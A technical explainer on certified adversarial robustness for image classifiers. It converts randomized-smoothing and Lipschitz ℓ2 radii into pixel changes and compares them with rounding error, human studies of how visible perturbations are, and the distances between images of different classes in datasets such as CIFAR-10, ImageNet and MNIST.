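A perturbation whose ℓ2 norm equals the radius r, spread equally over k pixel values, changes each value by 255·r/√k grey levels. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of norm 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 levels, ten by 80, 100 by 25 or 1,000 by 8. They use "pixel" to mean a single pixel value. A colour pixel has three of these, so turning one from black to white has a norm of √3, about 1.73, which exceeds a radius of 1.0.

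A change spread over the whole picture has k = d, the number of pixel values. The square root of d is about 388 for an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, 55.4 for CIFAR-10 and 28 for MNIST. The table gives the largest equal change, in grey levels, that fits within each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | Whole ImageNet picture | Whole CIFAR-10 picture | Patch of 10 by 10 pixels | One colour pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
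| 36/255 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 2.1 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.3 | 7.4 | 74 |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 4.6 | 15 | 147 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 14 | 44 | 255 |

A radius of 3.0, the largest in the 2019 ImageNet results, allows every pixel value to shift by about two grey levels. Alternatively, it allows three pixels to go from black to white, which changes nine colour values by 1 each and so has a norm of √9 = 3. On MNIST, the usual Lipschitz radius of 1.58 corresponds to a shift of 14 grey levels in every pixel, or to two pixels changing completely and a third by 70%.

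Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change it by far more than any of these radii. Suppose a 224 by 224 picture is black on the left and white on the right, with a sharp vertical edge between them. A one-pixel shift turns 224 pixels from black to white or the reverse. This changes 672 values, three per pixel, and the change has an ℓ2 norm of about 26. With half the contrast, the norm would be about 13, still more than four times 3.0.

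These conversions assume pixel values between 0 and 1. Many classifiers first standardise their input, subtracting each colour channel's average over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, a radius of 0.5 in the original units becomes 2.0 in the standardised ones. Cohen and colleagues report most of their radii in the original units. For comparisons with some earlier methods, they used those methods' preprocessing, and they warn that the resulting CIFAR-10 radii are not comparable with the rest.

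### Comparison with rounding error

An ordinary image file stores each pixel value in 8 bits, as a whole number of grey levels from 0 to 255. Light in a scene varies continuously, so saving a picture rounds every value to the nearest level. The rounding error is about equally likely to fall anywhere between −½ and +½ of a level, and the average of its square over that range is 1/12. Adding this up over d pixel values and taking the square root gives a typical ℓ2 error of

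√(d/12) grey levels.

Rounding every pixel value to a whole grey level moves an ImageNet image an L2 distance of 112 grey levels, or 0.44 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10 the distance is 16 levels, or 0.063. The distance hardly varies between images, because the variation in so many small rounding errors averages out, but it is smaller for images with large areas of pure black or white, which need no rounding.

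On ImageNet, a radius of 0.5 is only 14% larger than the rounding error from saving the picture as 8-bit values. The Lipschitz radius of 36/255 is less than a third of that error, so a certificate with that radius for the unrounded picture would not cover the 8-bit copy. On CIFAR-10, 36/255 is 2.25 times the rounding error.

Rounding errors point in an essentially random direction, so they do much less damage than adversarial perturbations of the same norm, which a certificate must also cover. The comparison therefore doesn't imply that rounding is likely to change an ImageNet prediction. It shows how little total change the radius allows, but doesn't measure how hard the radius was to prove.

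An attacker who alters an 8-bit image file is also limited to changing values by whole grey levels, so they can't shift every value in the 224 by 224 picture by a third of a level. Within a radius of 0.5, they could change at most 16,256 of the 150,528 values by one level each, or about 11%. Within a radius of 36/255, the limit is about 1,300 values, which is less than 1% of an ImageNet picture but 42% of a CIFAR-10 picture.

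### Radii at different resolutions

The formula for a smoothing radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), does not contain the input dimension d. Cohen and colleagues argue that this does not make certifying a fixed ℓ2 radius less impressive on a 224 by 224 image than on a 56 by 56 one, because larger images tolerate more noise. In their example, a photograph of a hummingbird with noise of σ = 0.5 is easy to recognise at 224 by 224 pixels and hard to recognise at 56 by 56. A classifier for larger images can therefore use a higher σ, which gives a larger radius.

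They prove a version of this for images that differ only in resolution:

1. Start with a smoothed classifier for small images, with noise level σ.
2. Build a classifier for images twice as wide and twice as high. It averages each block of 2 by 2 pixels and passes the resulting small image to the original base classifier.
3. Smooth the new classifier with noise of 2σ. The average of four independent noise values with standard deviation 2σ has standard deviation 2σ/√4 = σ, so the base classifier receives exactly the same kind of noisy image as before.
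4. The class probabilities are therefore unchanged, and the certified radius doubles because σ has doubled.

The proof is correct, but the doubled radius does not make the classifier more robust to changes that a viewer could see at both sizes. Doubling the image's width and height multiplies d by four and √d by two, so the largest uniform shift within the radius is the same number of grey levels as before. The ℓ2 norm of a mark covering the same part of the image also doubles, because each changed pixel becomes four, so the doubled radius covers the same marks as before.

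Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) showed the same effect experimentally in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 48 by 48 and 64 by 64, and raised σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. After they divided the certified radii by √d, the accuracy curves for the three sizes were similar. The ℓ2 radii of the largest images were thus about twice those of the originals, although enlarging an image adds no information.

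A reasonable way to compare radii across image sizes is to scale them by the ratio of the image widths, which is 7 between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 then corresponds to 0.99 on ImageNet, and 0.5 on ImageNet corresponds to 18/255 on CIFAR-10. By this measure, Lipschitz papers that report 36/255 on both datasets use a test seven times stricter on CIFAR-10, and their ImageNet radius of 1 is a closer match to 36/255 on CIFAR-10. This scaling suits changes that cover the same share of the picture, but not changes to a fixed number of pixels, which have the same norm at any resolution.

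Real datasets do not gain as much from resolution as the averaging proof suggests. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) first trained separate classifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8 by 8, 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels. With σ fixed at 0.12, the classifiers for higher resolutions were more accurate on noisy copies and had larger ℓ2 radii. They then compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and found that the median certified radius did not increase substantially, although the ImageNet images had 49 times as many pixel values.

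ImageNet images are seven times as wide as CIFAR-10 images, but ImageNet classifiers may not tolerate seven times the noise, because people collect high-resolution images for tasks that need the detail. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and telling two breeds of dog apart may depend on features that averaging neighbouring pixels would remove. The accuracies in the 2019 study also suggest that seven times the noise is too much. If noise tolerance scaled with image width, σ = 1.00 on ImageNet would be equivalent to 0.14 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 83% of images correctly at σ = 0.12, while the ImageNet classifier labelled only 44% correctly at σ = 1.00. This comparison cannot separate the effect of resolution from the effect of ImageNet being a harder task.

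### Converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

An ℓ∞ radius describes a cube around the image, whereas an ℓ2 radius describes a ball. If no value changes by more than ε, the sum of squared changes is at most dε², and so

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The two sides are equal when every value changes by exactly ε, which happens at the corners of the cube. The largest cube that an ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers therefore has radius R/√d, which equals the largest uniform shift in the table above.

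Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to an ℓ2 certificate also weakens the guarantee. An ℓ∞ radius of ε guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only ε, because a perturbation can put its whole norm into one pixel value. An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255, such as one obtained by bound propagation, therefore guarantees an ℓ2 radius of just 0.031, far smaller than a smoothing radius of 0.5. But it also covers a change of eight grey levels to every value at once, which has an ℓ2 norm of 12.2 on ImageNet. Neither certified region contains the other, so the two radii cannot be ranked.

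Between these two norms lie others, written ℓp, which take the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the changes. A larger p gives more weight to the largest change. For p of 2 or more, Kumar and colleagues give the radius that follows from an ℓ2 certificate as

R / d^(1/2 − 1/p).

An ℓ2 radius is divided by d^(1/4) to convert it to the ℓ4 norm and by √d to convert it to the ℓ∞ norm, where d is the number of input dimensions. On ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 becomes 0.051 in the ℓ4 norm and 0.0026 in the ℓ∞ norm.

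Blum and colleagues note that ℓ∞ perturbations of 8 and 16 grey levels have received significant attention in computer vision. They call these "8-pixel" and "16-pixel" attacks, although every pixel may change. On ImageNet, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 12.2 to cover all ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8 levels. With the standard 100,000 noisy copies of an image, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Reaching 12.2 would therefore require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white.

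The loss matters less on small images. For CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of only 0.435 is enough to cover an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. In 2020, Blum and colleagues certified 62.6% of test images at this ℓ∞ radius, compared with 50.0% for the interval method of Gowal and colleagues, which works with cubes directly. Later denoising methods certify 66% at the larger ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

### Why other kinds of noise do not help

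Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm because it spreads equally in every direction. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might give similarly natural guarantees for other norms. Results from 2020 show that, for ℓp norms with p above 2, these distributions cannot avoid the loss of certified radius in high dimensions.

The proof by Kumar and colleagues uses a deliberately awkward base classifier, which adds up the changes to all d pixel values and switches class when the total passes a threshold. If the noise is independent for each value, increases and decreases largely cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by ε moves the total by εd, because nothing cancels. This shift equals one standard deviation of the noise when ε is σ/√d, and a few times that amount is enough to change the smoothed prediction. A certificate that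 relies only on the class probabilities has to allow for this classifier, so its ℓ∞ radius must shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

With two classes, their bound on the ℓ∞ radius is

σ / √(2d(1 − p_A)),

for any symmetric, continuous noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixel values. When p_A is 0.99, this is about three times the Gaussian radius. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Gaussian noise gives 0.38 of a grey level, and no other noise of this kind could give more than 1.2.

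A different noise distribution could still help if it interfered less with classification, which would raise p_A. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by retraining the classifier for each shape of noise. For a given σ, the shape made almost no difference to p_A.

Some noise shapes are much worse than Gaussian noise. Noise drawn uniformly from a cube always gives a certified ℓ∞ radius below 2√3·σ/d, even though a cube seems the obvious match for the ℓ∞ norm. If the cube has side 2b, moving it by ε along every axis leaves only a fraction (1 − ε/2b)^d of it overlapping its old position, and with 150,528 axes the overlap almost vanishes after a tiny shift. With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, the radius would be less than 0.0015 of a grey level. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) works out which noise is best for a given set of perturbations when the correct class barely has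 a majority. The contours of that noise form a Wulff crystal. If the set has finitely many corners, the crystal is built by adding together line segments that correspond to those corners.

Blum and colleagues proved a more general result, which also covers noise that is correlated between pixels. For a guarantee to hold for every base classifier, shifted and unshifted noise must be hard to tell apart for any permitted shift. This requires the noise's spread in the direction of the shift to be comparable to the shift's length. The corners of an ℓ∞ cube lie at a distance of ε√d from its centre, and at least d/2 of the directions towards them are at right angles to one another. The noise must be wide in all of these directions, so its variance must grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels.

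This theorem establishes a rate of growth, but its constants are too loose to rule out a particular radius on ImageNet. For an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, with 75% of the noisy copies assigned to the leading class and 25% to its rival, the theorem requires an average noise level of only about 0.6, whereas Gaussian noise would need 18. The bound of Kumar and colleagues is more informative, requiring at least 8.6 for any noise that is independent across pixel values. A classifier could hardly work at that level. Averaging the noisy picture down to 8 by 8 pixels would still leave noise of about 0.31 on each value. Kumar and colleagues could not certify the median CIFAR-10 image at that size with noise of 0.25, and CIFAR-10 has only ten classes.

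Approximating ℓ∞ with an ℓp norm of large finite p does not help either. In *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, Hayes (2020) certified non-negligible radii in the ℓ3, ℓ4 and ℓ5 norms, but the method's radius shrinks toward zero as p increases. For an ImageNet picture, p would have to be about 1.35 million for the ℓp unit ball to fill 99% of the ℓ∞ cube.

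Higher resolution does not by itself shrink the certified ℓ2 radius, although some papers conclude that it does. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound on the ℓ2 radius that contains the factor 5/√d, where d is the number of pixel values, and concludes that the radius diminishes as d grows. However, the bound multiplies this factor by the radius of a ball that holds a share p_A of the noise. For Gaussian noise on a large image, that radius is close to σ√d, so the square roots cancel and leave a limit of about 5σ at any resolution. The ℓ2 radius would shrink only if the total length of the noise stayed fixed as d grew.

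Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the number of dimensions before smoothing. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) does this by adding the noise in a low-dimensional space that excludes statistically unimportant features that are vulnerable to attack. If a system instead simply averages a 224 by 224 picture down to 32 by 32 before adding noise, its ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by 55.4 rather than 388, which is seven times larger for the same σ. By the argument for 2 by 2 blocks, though, this is equivalent to adding seven times as much noise to the full picture and then averaging, so the larger radius requires discarding all detail finer than seven pixels. A projection learned from the data may lose less of what distinguishes the classes.

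## Whether people can see perturbations of that size

Whether people can see a perturbation has to be tested by experiment, and the result depends on who the viewers are, how long they look, what screen they use and what the experimenter asks them to do. Someone who sees a perturbed photograph for one second may miss a faint grain that is obvious to someone who can switch between it and the original. A certified radius doesn't account for any of these conditions.

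How large a perturbation can be before it affects people's responses depends most on the task, because people can notice changes far too small to alter what they think the picture shows. A viewer may see heavy grain all over a photograph of a horse and still call it a horse. Perturbations can therefore be much larger when viewers only have to name the class correctly than when they must not notice any change.

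### What experimenters ask people to do

Most studies use one of four tasks:

- Viewers see two images in turn and say whether they are the same. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, showed each image for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between.
- Viewers strengthen a perturbation step by step and stop when they first notice it, which gives a "just noticeable difference". Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, let people step back to the original at any time.
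- Viewers see single images and judge whether each has been altered. In the version that *SCOOTER* (2025) proposes, people rate each image on a five-point scale and may never see the original of an altered one. Failing two of six attention checks marks a participant as inattentive.
- Viewers name the class. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test that enlarges MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 256 by 256 pixels and offers a "Cannot tell" button beside the ten classes, so that lucky guesses are less likely to count as recognition.

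The task should match the use. Sen and colleagues point out that a person inspecting images for signs of attack may not have the original, which would make the task harder than the one in their experiment.

### How visible attacks on photographs are

Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 pairs of photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Each pair contained an original and an adversarial version of it, made by one of seven attacks at one of three strengths. Viewers also saw some identical pairs and called 4.1% of them "different", which gives a rate of false alarms. The table lists the share of altered pairs that they called "different":

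| Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm up to 2.35, 4.7 or 9.4 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| ℓ∞ norm up to 2, 4 or 8 grey levels | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| Changes to JPEG frequencies | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Local warping | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| Perceptual attack, PPGD | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| Perceptual attack, LPA | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 2.35 raised the share of "different" answers only about four percentage points above the rate for identical pairs. Doubling the norm to 4.7 added another four points, and doubling it again added 39. These perturbations came from attacks on classifiers trained to resist such attacks, and may look different from perturbations that fool an ordinary network.

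Newer studies mostly use the ℓ∞ norm, and their results for a bound of 8 grey levels vary widely. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), viewers compared original and perturbed photographs of faces. They did no better than chance for changes of up to 4 grey levels and were correct 60.8% of the time at 8. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), viewers judged single images and identified only 27.4% of the altered ones at 8 levels and 42% at 16, even though they knew to look for perturbations.

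At the other extreme, Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, found that viewers spotted over 80% of perturbed images at 8 levels. The 330 viewers had some help, because they saw examples of perturbed images before judging 50 bird photographs each. Those were ten originals and four altered versions of each, so viewers could compare versions from memory. Four in five images were also perturbed, which rewards anyone who tends to answer "perturbed". Even so, viewers mostly missed changes of 1 or 2 levels, in line with the 7% that Laidlaw and colleagues measured at 2 levels.

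### Equal norms with unequal visibility

Sen and colleagues tested whether any norm of the pixel changes can predict what people notice. They used three photographs of 299 by 299 pixels (a panda, a macaw and a cat) and perturbed each in ten ways. Of 68 participants, 42 passed all the attention checks. Eight of the ten perturbations moved a chosen set of pixel values towards mid-grey by the same number of levels, so each participant's stopping point converts directly to an ℓ2 norm. The median results include:

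| Picture | What changes | Noticed at (grey levels) | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 96 scattered pixels, all three colours | 31 | 2.1 |
| Panda | 288 scattered pixels, red only | 57.5 | 3.8 |
| Panda | A central square of 101 by 101 pixels | 6 | 4.1 |
| Panda | The whole picture | 9.5 | 19.3 |
| Cat | A central rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels | 35 | 2.3 |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 | 2.5 |
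| Cat | 288 scattered red values | 62 | 4.1 |
| Cat | A central square of 101 by 101 pixels | 12 | 8.2 |

In the panda image, people noticed scattered dots in full colour at an ℓ2 norm of 2.1, but they noticed a slight loss of contrast over the whole picture only at 19.3, about nine times as high.

Choosing a different ℓp norm cannot fix this, because these norms ignore where a change is. Two perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount have equal ℓp norms for every p. But people look at eyes, so on the cat they noticed a change of 37 levels to 288 red values around the eyes, while 288 scattered red values had to change by 62 levels to be noticed.

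The panda results conflict with every ℓp norm in another way. Fading the whole picture by 6 levels changes every pixel that fading the central square changes, plus others, so its norm is larger. Yet people noticed the fading at 6 levels in the square and only at 9.5 in the whole picture. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the panda's black and white fur. Of the measures they tried, the 3-norm came closest to a constant threshold, but it still varies about threefold across the four panda results above.

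People can miss a small perturbation even when it is concentrated in a few pixels. Many participants never noticed a change to the red value of a single pixel, even at the maximum of 128 levels, which has an ℓ2 norm of 0.5. The changes that people noticed at the lowest norms in the table covered about a hundred pixels, enough to form a visible patch or scattered dots.

At larger norms, perturbations of equal size can also differ in how much they affect people's ability to name an image's class. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) compares two adversarial versions of each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, both at an ℓ2 distance of 6 from the original. The search for the first version started from an image with high structural similarity to the original, and the search for the second started from one with low similarity. Structural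 similarity is a score based on brightness, contrast and local pattern. People named the right class for 93% of the originals, 89% of the first set and 57% of the second. With an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, the figures were 91%, 79% and 36%. The paper's three studies had 399 participants in total, and the third study used MNIST digits and measured perturbations by the number of altered pixels.

Sharif and colleagues concluded from the 89% that 6 was a reasonable bound for ℓ2 attacks. That holds only if the aim is to keep the class recognisable. A norm of 6 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes every value by about 28 grey levels, far more than people needed to notice a change in the other studies. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that naming a class is only a proxy for similarity and does not measure whether an attack is inconspicuous.

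Some attacks are also harder to see than others within the same ℓ∞ bound. The 2026 study showed ten people 40 images from four attack methods, all with a bound of 16 grey levels, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one method, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. These percentages rank the methods by visibility but are not detection rates, because all 40 images were perturbed and everyone had to pick 20, which fixed the average at about 50%.

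Small rotations and shifts, by contrast, can have a large norm but little visible effect. Sharif and colleagues show two CIFAR-10 images, a dog and a horse, that a network misclassified after they were moved slightly. Each moved image was at an ℓ2 distance of at least 15.8 from its original, seven times the largest radius that smoothing papers usually report for CIFAR-10, and at least 3,010 of its 3,072 pixel values had changed. Sharif and colleagues judged the images similar by eye and did not test them on participants. Whether a person notices a rotation also depends on the task. When the two images alternate in the same place, the object appears to move, but a viewer who sees only the rotated image has little reason to suspect a change.

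### Distances designed to match human vision

A perceptual distance is a computed distance between images designed to agree with human judgements of similarity. Laidlaw and colleagues used one called LPIPS, which compares how a neural network responds to the two images. At each layer of the network and each position in the image, it rescales the vector of responses to length 1. It then adjusts for the size of each layer and joins all the layers into one long vector φ(x). The distance is

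d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Moving a picture's fine grain slightly can change many pixel values but leave these responses much the same.

They computed this distance with several networks and compared it with the results of their viewing study. The distance computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, matched the results best, with a correlation of 0.94 between distance and visibility. Even an untrained network gave a better match than the ℓ2 norm.

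The correlation of 0.94 is between averages, one for each attack at each strength, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts visibility for a single image. Another reason for some caution is that the study's two perceptual attacks had the same limits on AlexNet distance, but at the medium setting viewers called 9% of the PPGD pairs and 27% of the LPA pairs "different". PPGD may not have used the full distance allowed, or LPA may have found changes that people notice but that barely affect the AlexNet distance.

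Sen and colleagues also tested distances inside a neural network, Inception V3, with much worse results. They compared only its last hidden layer. For the macaw, a just noticeable change had a median distance of 1.8 when it consisted of scattered red dots and 13.6 when it was an adversarial perturbation. The adversarial distance was probably larger because the attack was designed to fool Inception V3 itself, which requires a large change near the network's output. LPIPS also includes the early layers, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not test scattered dots, so the two studies do not contradict each other. But the 0.94 may not hold for kinds of perturbation other than the seven attacks.

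Structural similarity, an older alternative, has both faults of a pixel norm. Its highest possible score is 1, and Sharif and colleagues found a score of 0.89 for two pictures of different animals but only 0.36 for the horse and its slightly moved copy.

### A range of thresholds

No single ℓ2 distance separates visible from invisible perturbations, but researchers can estimate a range by fixing the viewers, display and task, then finding the norm at which half the viewers notice each of several kinds of perturbation. Among the kinds tested, a certified radius below the lowest of these thresholds covers only changes that most viewers would miss, and a radius above the highest covers all such changes. A radius between the two covers some visible changes and leaves out some invisible ones.

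For the panda, the range runs from about 2 to 19. The upper end would be about 14 for a picture 224 pixels wide, because a change to the whole picture has a smaller norm when the picture is narrower. Of the usual ImageNet radii, 0.5 and 1.0 are below this range, and 2.0 and 3.0 are near its lower end. A radius of 19 would also cover some obvious changes, such as turning a block of 11 by 11 pixels from black to white.

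The lower end could be too high, because Sen and colleagues did not look for the most visible perturbation of a given norm. A smooth spot on a clear sky might be noticeable at a norm well below 2. Their photographs also contain a lot of texture, which can hide small changes.

The task can also affect the thresholds. Participants in the adjustment task noticed an adversarial perturbation of the macaw at a median norm of 4.1, or about 3.1 after scaling to a width of 224 pixels. In the one-second task of Laidlaw and colleagues, half of the answers were "different" at a norm of 9.4. The attacks and pictures also differed, but being able to step back and forth probably helped participants in the adjustment task.

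None of these studies measured just noticeable differences on CIFAR-10 images, but scaling by image width gives a rough guide. The ImageNet norms of 2.35, 4.7 and 9.4 then correspond to 0.34, 0.67 and 1.34 on CIFAR-10. The true thresholds may be lower, because enlarging a CIFAR-10 image turns its pixels into coarse blocks, which are probably easier to see than fine grain. The usual smoothing radii for CIFAR-10 run from 0.25 to 2.25, so most people would miss a change at the smallest radius but notice one at the largest.

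### Whether the radii are too small to matter

Cullen and colleagues object that current certificates are often too small to exclude imperceptible attacks, and the viewing studies support this objection. On ImageNet, people barely noticed adversarial perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 2.35, which the 2019 smoothing classifiers excluded for fewer than one image in five. At a norm of 4.7, viewers called only 12% of pairs "different". The highest sampling ceiling of the smoothing classifiers is 3.81, so none of them could exclude perturbations of norm 4.7 for any image.

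But undefended networks, which are trained without any protection against attack, fail at much smaller distances. Cohen and colleagues compared the certified accuracy of their smoothed network with the accuracy of an undefended network of the same design under DeepFool, an attack that searches for small ℓ2 perturbations. They found that the smoothed network was substantially more robust.

Redgrave and Czajka later tested undefended networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, one network's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 39.2% when every pixel value could change by up to one grey level, and to 6.5% with two levels. These changes have ℓ2 norms of at most 0.22 and 0.44, so an attacker allowed any change within those ℓ2 limits could reduce accuracy at least as much. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with changes limited to an ℓ2 norm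 of 1, and its accuracy fell from 94.8% to zero.

Certified accuracy on the same dataset is much higher:

| ℓ2 distance on CIFAR-10 | Undefended network under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | at most 39% | at least 76% |
| 0.44 | at most 6.5% | at least 66% |
| 1.0 | 0% | at least 14% |

The certified figures come from scores at slightly larger radii. A denoising method scored 76% at 0.25 and 66% at 0.5, and the 2019 method scored 14% at 1.5. The undefended figures are upper bounds and the certified ones are lower bounds, so the real gap is at least this wide.

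The result is similar for high-resolution photographs. Redgrave and Czajka tested a network that identified bird species with 73.7% accuracy. When they allowed each pixel value to change by up to one grey level, accuracy fell to 0.15%, and their viewers almost always missed the change. The ℓ2 norm of that change is at most 1.52. Smoothing's 19% accuracy on ImageNet is far higher, even though the radius is larger (2.0) and the task is harder.

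The reply shows that a radius of 0.5 is large enough to matter, because it excludes attacks that would otherwise succeed. But it does not answer the objection that many imperceptible attacks lie outside that radius.

Certificates compare less favorably with networks trained on adversarial examples than with undefended ones. A network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on ℓ2 attacks kept 41.0% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes under AutoAttack at a distance of 4.7, which is larger than the 2019 certificates could guarantee. No proof rules out a stronger attack that would lower this figure. The result suggests that networks can resist larger perturbations than current methods can certify, although choosing among 100 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000.

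Larger ℓ2 radii would not fully answer the objection either. Cullen and colleagues call the size of a certified region a reliable proxy for how easily people can detect attacks, but not when attacks rotate or shift the image. The network trained on ℓ2 attacks illustrates the problem, with an accuracy of 22.8% under local warping that viewers noticed in 17% of pairs, and 0.5% under the LPA attack, which they noticed in 27%.

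## How far an image is from one of another class

A certified radius is too large if its region contains an image that people would put in a different class. Such images usually lie well beyond the distance at which people first notice a change. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that perturbations should be imperceptible. Researchers limit the size of perturbations so that they can assume an altered image keeps its original label without asking anyone to check, and Goodfellow recommends using the largest limit that keeps the class the same.

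### The label-changing distance

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the class of an image x as

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }.

Here y is the true label of x, O(x + Δ) is the label that people give the perturbed image, and ⊥ means that they cannot assign it to any class. The formula resembles the one for the robust radius, with people in place of the classifier.

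An image that nobody can label does not count as an image of another class. Fading a photograph of a dog to plain grey removes the dog but does not produce a picture of a cat. Most classifiers have to return some class for every image, and no class is right or wrong for a grey rectangle, so a certificate that covers the rectangle does not include a wrong answer there, whereas one that keeps the answer "dog" for a picture of a cat does.

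The value of ε* also depends on how much of the panel must agree that the label has changed. Viewers disagree about pictures halfway between two classes, so the experimenter has to choose a threshold. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed when at least 70% of their evaluators agreed on a new one.

If a perturbation changes an image's true label, its size is an upper bound on ε*(x). A lower bound would require showing that no image within that distance has a new label. For a neural network's labels, this can be proved mathematically because the network is a known formula. A panel's answers follow no known formula, so someone would have to show the panel every image in the region. Changing each value of a CIFAR-10 image by at most one grey level allows up to 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits.

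Comparing a certified radius with a known upper bound on ε* is therefore conclusive only if the radius is larger, in which case the certified region contains an image with a different true label. If the radius is smaller, the region may still contain such an image that nobody has found.

### Nearest images of different classes

Two dataset images with different true labels give an upper bound at once, because the difference between them is a perturbation that turns one into the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched four datasets for the closest such pairs in the ℓ∞ norm:

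| Dataset | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish. Yang and colleagues resized its images to 64 by 64 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 54 grey levels apart, nearly seven times the usual attack radius of 8.

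The measurements exclude a handful of images, including three that each appear twice in Restricted ImageNet, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog. The distance between the copies is zero, which reflects a labelling problem rather than a visible change to the image.

For the ℓ2 norm, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, list the smallest distances between classes, also after removing duplicates and corrupted images:

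| Dataset | Images compared | Smallest ℓ2 distance | Half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 3.03 | 1.52 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10,000 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs | 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 3.61 | 1.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 98,139 | 5.24 | 2.62 |

Most of these figures come from subsets, and adding images can reduce the smallest distance but not increase it. In the ℓ∞ norm, Risse and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.27 among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.212 for the full training set. For MNIST, Goodfellow reports a four and a nine that are 2.83 apart in the ℓ2 norm. They are closer than any pair in the subset, even though Goodfellow's search left out the digit 1 because many ones look like sevens.

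Goodfellow's comparison also shows a weakness of the ℓ2 norm. Random noise of up to 0.3 on every pixel value moved a picture of a four by an ℓ2 distance of 4.8, and the picture still showed a four. An ℓ2 region large enough to cover this harmless noise would need a radius well above 2.83, the distance between the four and the nine.

### Certified regions of different classes cannot overlap

Suppose that two images are a distance D apart. A classifier labels one "four" with a certified radius of R₁ and the other "nine" with a certified radius of R₂. If R₁ + R₂ were greater than D, the two regions would overlap somewhere on the straight line between the images. The classifier would have to label a picture there both "four" and "nine", which is impossible. Therefore

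R₁ + R₂ ≤ D.

The argument works for any norm. Every image on the line between the two originals is a blend of them, so its pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

If the two digits in the MNIST pair at distance 2.83 have equal certified radii, each radius can be at most 1.42. So no classifier can label both digits correctly and certify both at 1.58, the usual radius for Lipschitz networks on MNIST.

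The closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes in the subset are 3.61 apart, so if both have the same certified radius, it can be at most about 1.8. Smoothing papers also report certified accuracy at radii of 2.0 and 2.25, where at most one of the two images can count as certified. This pair lowers certified accuracy by only one image in 10,000. The total reduction depends on how many images have a neighbour of another class within twice the radius, and that number can't be worked out from the smallest distance.

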